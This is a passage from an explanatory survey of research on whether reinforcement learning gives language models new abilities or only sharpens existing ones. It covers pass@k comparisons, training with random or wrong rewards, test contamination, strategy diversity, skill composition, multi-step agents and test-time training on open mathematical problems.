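The totals combine very different results on individual tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate for one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the base model and the trained model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzles, the first version of the *ProRL* model still led at the largest number of attempts, which supports the original claim for those tasks.

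AIME results are hard to interpret when models get thousands of attempts. The starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 83.3%, but random guessing would find nearly every answer in that many attempts. Training also makes a model's final answers less varied, so it is less likely to reach the right one by luck. This problem affects programming tasks less, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

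Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same set of problems. They tested the models on olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each. Supervised fine-tuning led the model to solve 49 problems that the starting model had not, and to fail on 25 that it had solved, while reinforcement learning gained 25 and lost 61. Written solutions can show a model methods it rarely uses, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen a method after it appears in the model's own attempts.

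### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, it might not need an accurate reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times and changed only what earned a reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
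| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Choshen and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind in 2019, when a constant reward improved a translation model almost as much as a real one. But Llama and OLMo models barely improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were published after the model's training cutoff. The other rewards changed that score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

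One explanation is that training made the Qwen model reason in Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%, even when the reward was random. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so the increased use of code can't account for the whole gain.

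The 2026 revision of the paper traces the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards push each token's probability up about as often as down. But clipping limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, as it does in entropy collapse, so the noise gradually strengthens the model's existing tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly found that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

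Others suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and attributed them to contamination, meaning test problems in the training data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newly made test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

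Contamination cannot explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two types of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), rewards assigned by coin toss raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts consisted of an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a question. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

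These experiments make a higher pass@1 poor evidence that a model learned from its reward, especially on an old test. But correct rewards still did better than random ones on problems the models could not have memorized, so the experiments do not show that correct rewards teach nothing.

### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one study. They gave a Qwen3 model and a Gemma model up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after training. Most often, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

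By contrast, training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle that *ProRL*'s supporters also cite. Before training, the model solved only about a third of the puzzles even once in 1,024 attempts, so its 3.8% average came from those puzzles rather than from a small chance of solving every puzzle. After training, it solved about half of them at least once.

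Whether pass@1024 rose or fell also depended on the model and the training data. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose even though its pass@1 fell. The same mathematics training moved pass@1024 on AIME 2025 in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

To see what had changed, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before training and another 16 after. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that relied on the same central idea, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared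 in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question.

A strategy that doesn't appear in 16 answers from the starting model isn't necessarily new. If the model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 answers will use it. If the model uses it 1% of the time, the chance is 85%. A second set of 16 answers from the same model would also contain strategies missing from the first.

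However, chance alone probably doesn't explain the full 12.7%. If training had changed nothing, a single rare strategy could account for at most about 2.2% of such answers on average, so each question would need at least six rare strategies to reach 12.7%. More likely, training made some rare strategies common.

In one of their examples, a programming question asks for the places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the starting model's answers compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a standard method that repeatedly halves a sorted list. But the starting model had used binary search on another question in the same test, so the trained model had learned when to use a method that the starting model could already use.

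Cheng and colleagues also proved that pass@k can rise or fall even if training only changes how often a model uses its existing strategies. The change at a given k depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/k. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to almost 100%, although pass@1 rises by less than one percentage point. If training lowers the rate on another problem from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of solving that problem falls by the same amount. A change in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained a strategy or lost one altogether.

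### What should count as new?

A language model's last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any text of finite length. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Under that definition, taken literally, no training could ever add an ability, because even an untrained network would eventually write every correct answer. (Sampling software often excludes the least likely tokens, which does make some texts impossible, but that is a setting of the software and not a limit on what the model knows.)

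Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for developers to run. Wu and colleagues set an explicit threshold. They call a problem accessible if the model's success rate on it exceeds some small value ε, and they say training adds an ability when it raises that rate from below ε to above it. Whether training adds abilities then depends on the choice of ε. Failing 1,024 times in a row is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and failing 16,384 times with a rate of up to about 0.02%.

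If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, making that solution reliable takes only about 20 bits of information, but it makes the model much more useful in practice. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts would take 10 billion tokens, and someone would still have to recognize the one correct answer. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker can do this, but users rarely have one. Training the model to give the right answer on its first attempt removes the need for a checker.

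It seems reasonable to say that this is a new ability from the user's point of view, but that training did not give the model knowledge it lacked. Both sides of the dispute can accept that description. The remaining question is whether reinforcement learning can find such rare solutions.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes add abilities by building them from familiar parts. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model already gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the whole solution 36% of the time.

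### Combining known skills

Small controlled experiments support this account and show its limits. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of these chains, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, the model could solve games with more numbers than it had practised on and build expressions with structures it had not used in training.

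Other experiments found no such transfer. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) pretrained small models on two operations separately, then tested them on one followed by the other. The models scored 0%, and GRPO did not improve on that, because they never produced a correct answer to reinforce. GRPO did help when pretraining included a modest number of combined examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model trained on separate mathematical skills struggled to combine them, and its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a different kind of solution.

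The starting model's success rate explains much of the difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems to control everything its models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were ones the model found difficult but could occasionally solve. Many of the mathematics tests in this dispute don't leave that room. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning could hardly have expanded the set of problems it could solve on that test.

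### Agents over many steps

Long tasks for agents should favour reinforcement learning, because they consist of many steps that a model can often do separately but rarely completes in sequence. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using 200 practice questions. They then compared which of 100 test questions in each category it could solve within 64 attempts:

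| Type of question | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the search tool | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. Training included no mathematics, so the first row gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22% of the time. For the two search categories combined, which had ten gains and two losses, the figure is about 4%. Their own analysis also found that training mostly shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used, and improved how it drew conclusions from what it found.

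*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models in most of the mathematics studies. But when the researchers allowed only a few turns per attempt, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the starting models did better.

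The trained agent's individual decisions were no better than the starting model's. In the same situation, it made the better next move in 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of game positions. But it recovered better from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong move, the trained agent made the better next move about two thirds of the time, and it went on to complete 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

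The starting model also assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own. Over a whole successful attempt, though, the small differences compounded, and the trained agent gave its transcript a probability e^228, or about 10^99, times as high as the starting model did. Training can therefore make a long sequence far more likely without making any single step unusual. The starting model would not necessarily need 10^99 attempts to succeed, because many other transcripts would also complete the task.

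### A test on open mathematical problems

Testing on unsolved problems rules out memorization as an explanation, because there is no known answer to memorize. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one unsolved problem at a time. Each run had 50 updates with 512 attempts per update. For comparison, they took the best of the same total number of attempts, 25,600, by the same model without further training.

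The mathematical problems asked for a function that proves a tighter bound on some quantity, so a program could score every attempt by the bound it achieved. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap problem | First autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| Best earlier AI result | 0.380924 | 1.50314 |
| Untrained model, best of 25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
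| Model trained on the problem | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

The trained model set a record on both. On a third problem it fell just short of the best earlier result. In a contest to write fast code for graphics processors, its best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on one processor, compared with 5,390 for the untrained model's best and 1,371 for the best human entry.

Because the model and the number of attempts were the same, this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than most, but not completely. The trained model could start from its own best earlier solutions, while the untrained model started from scratch each time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a search program that let the untrained model build on earlier solutions. It reached 1.50719 on the autocorrelation problem, better than independent attempts but well short of the trained model. However, the search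 program was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

On the Erdős problem, the model without reinforcement learning had already beaten every earlier result through repeated attempts alone. A mathematical discovery by a model trained with reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the training made the discovery possible. Showing that would require comparing the model with its version before that training, given the same tools, number of attempts and access to earlier solutions.
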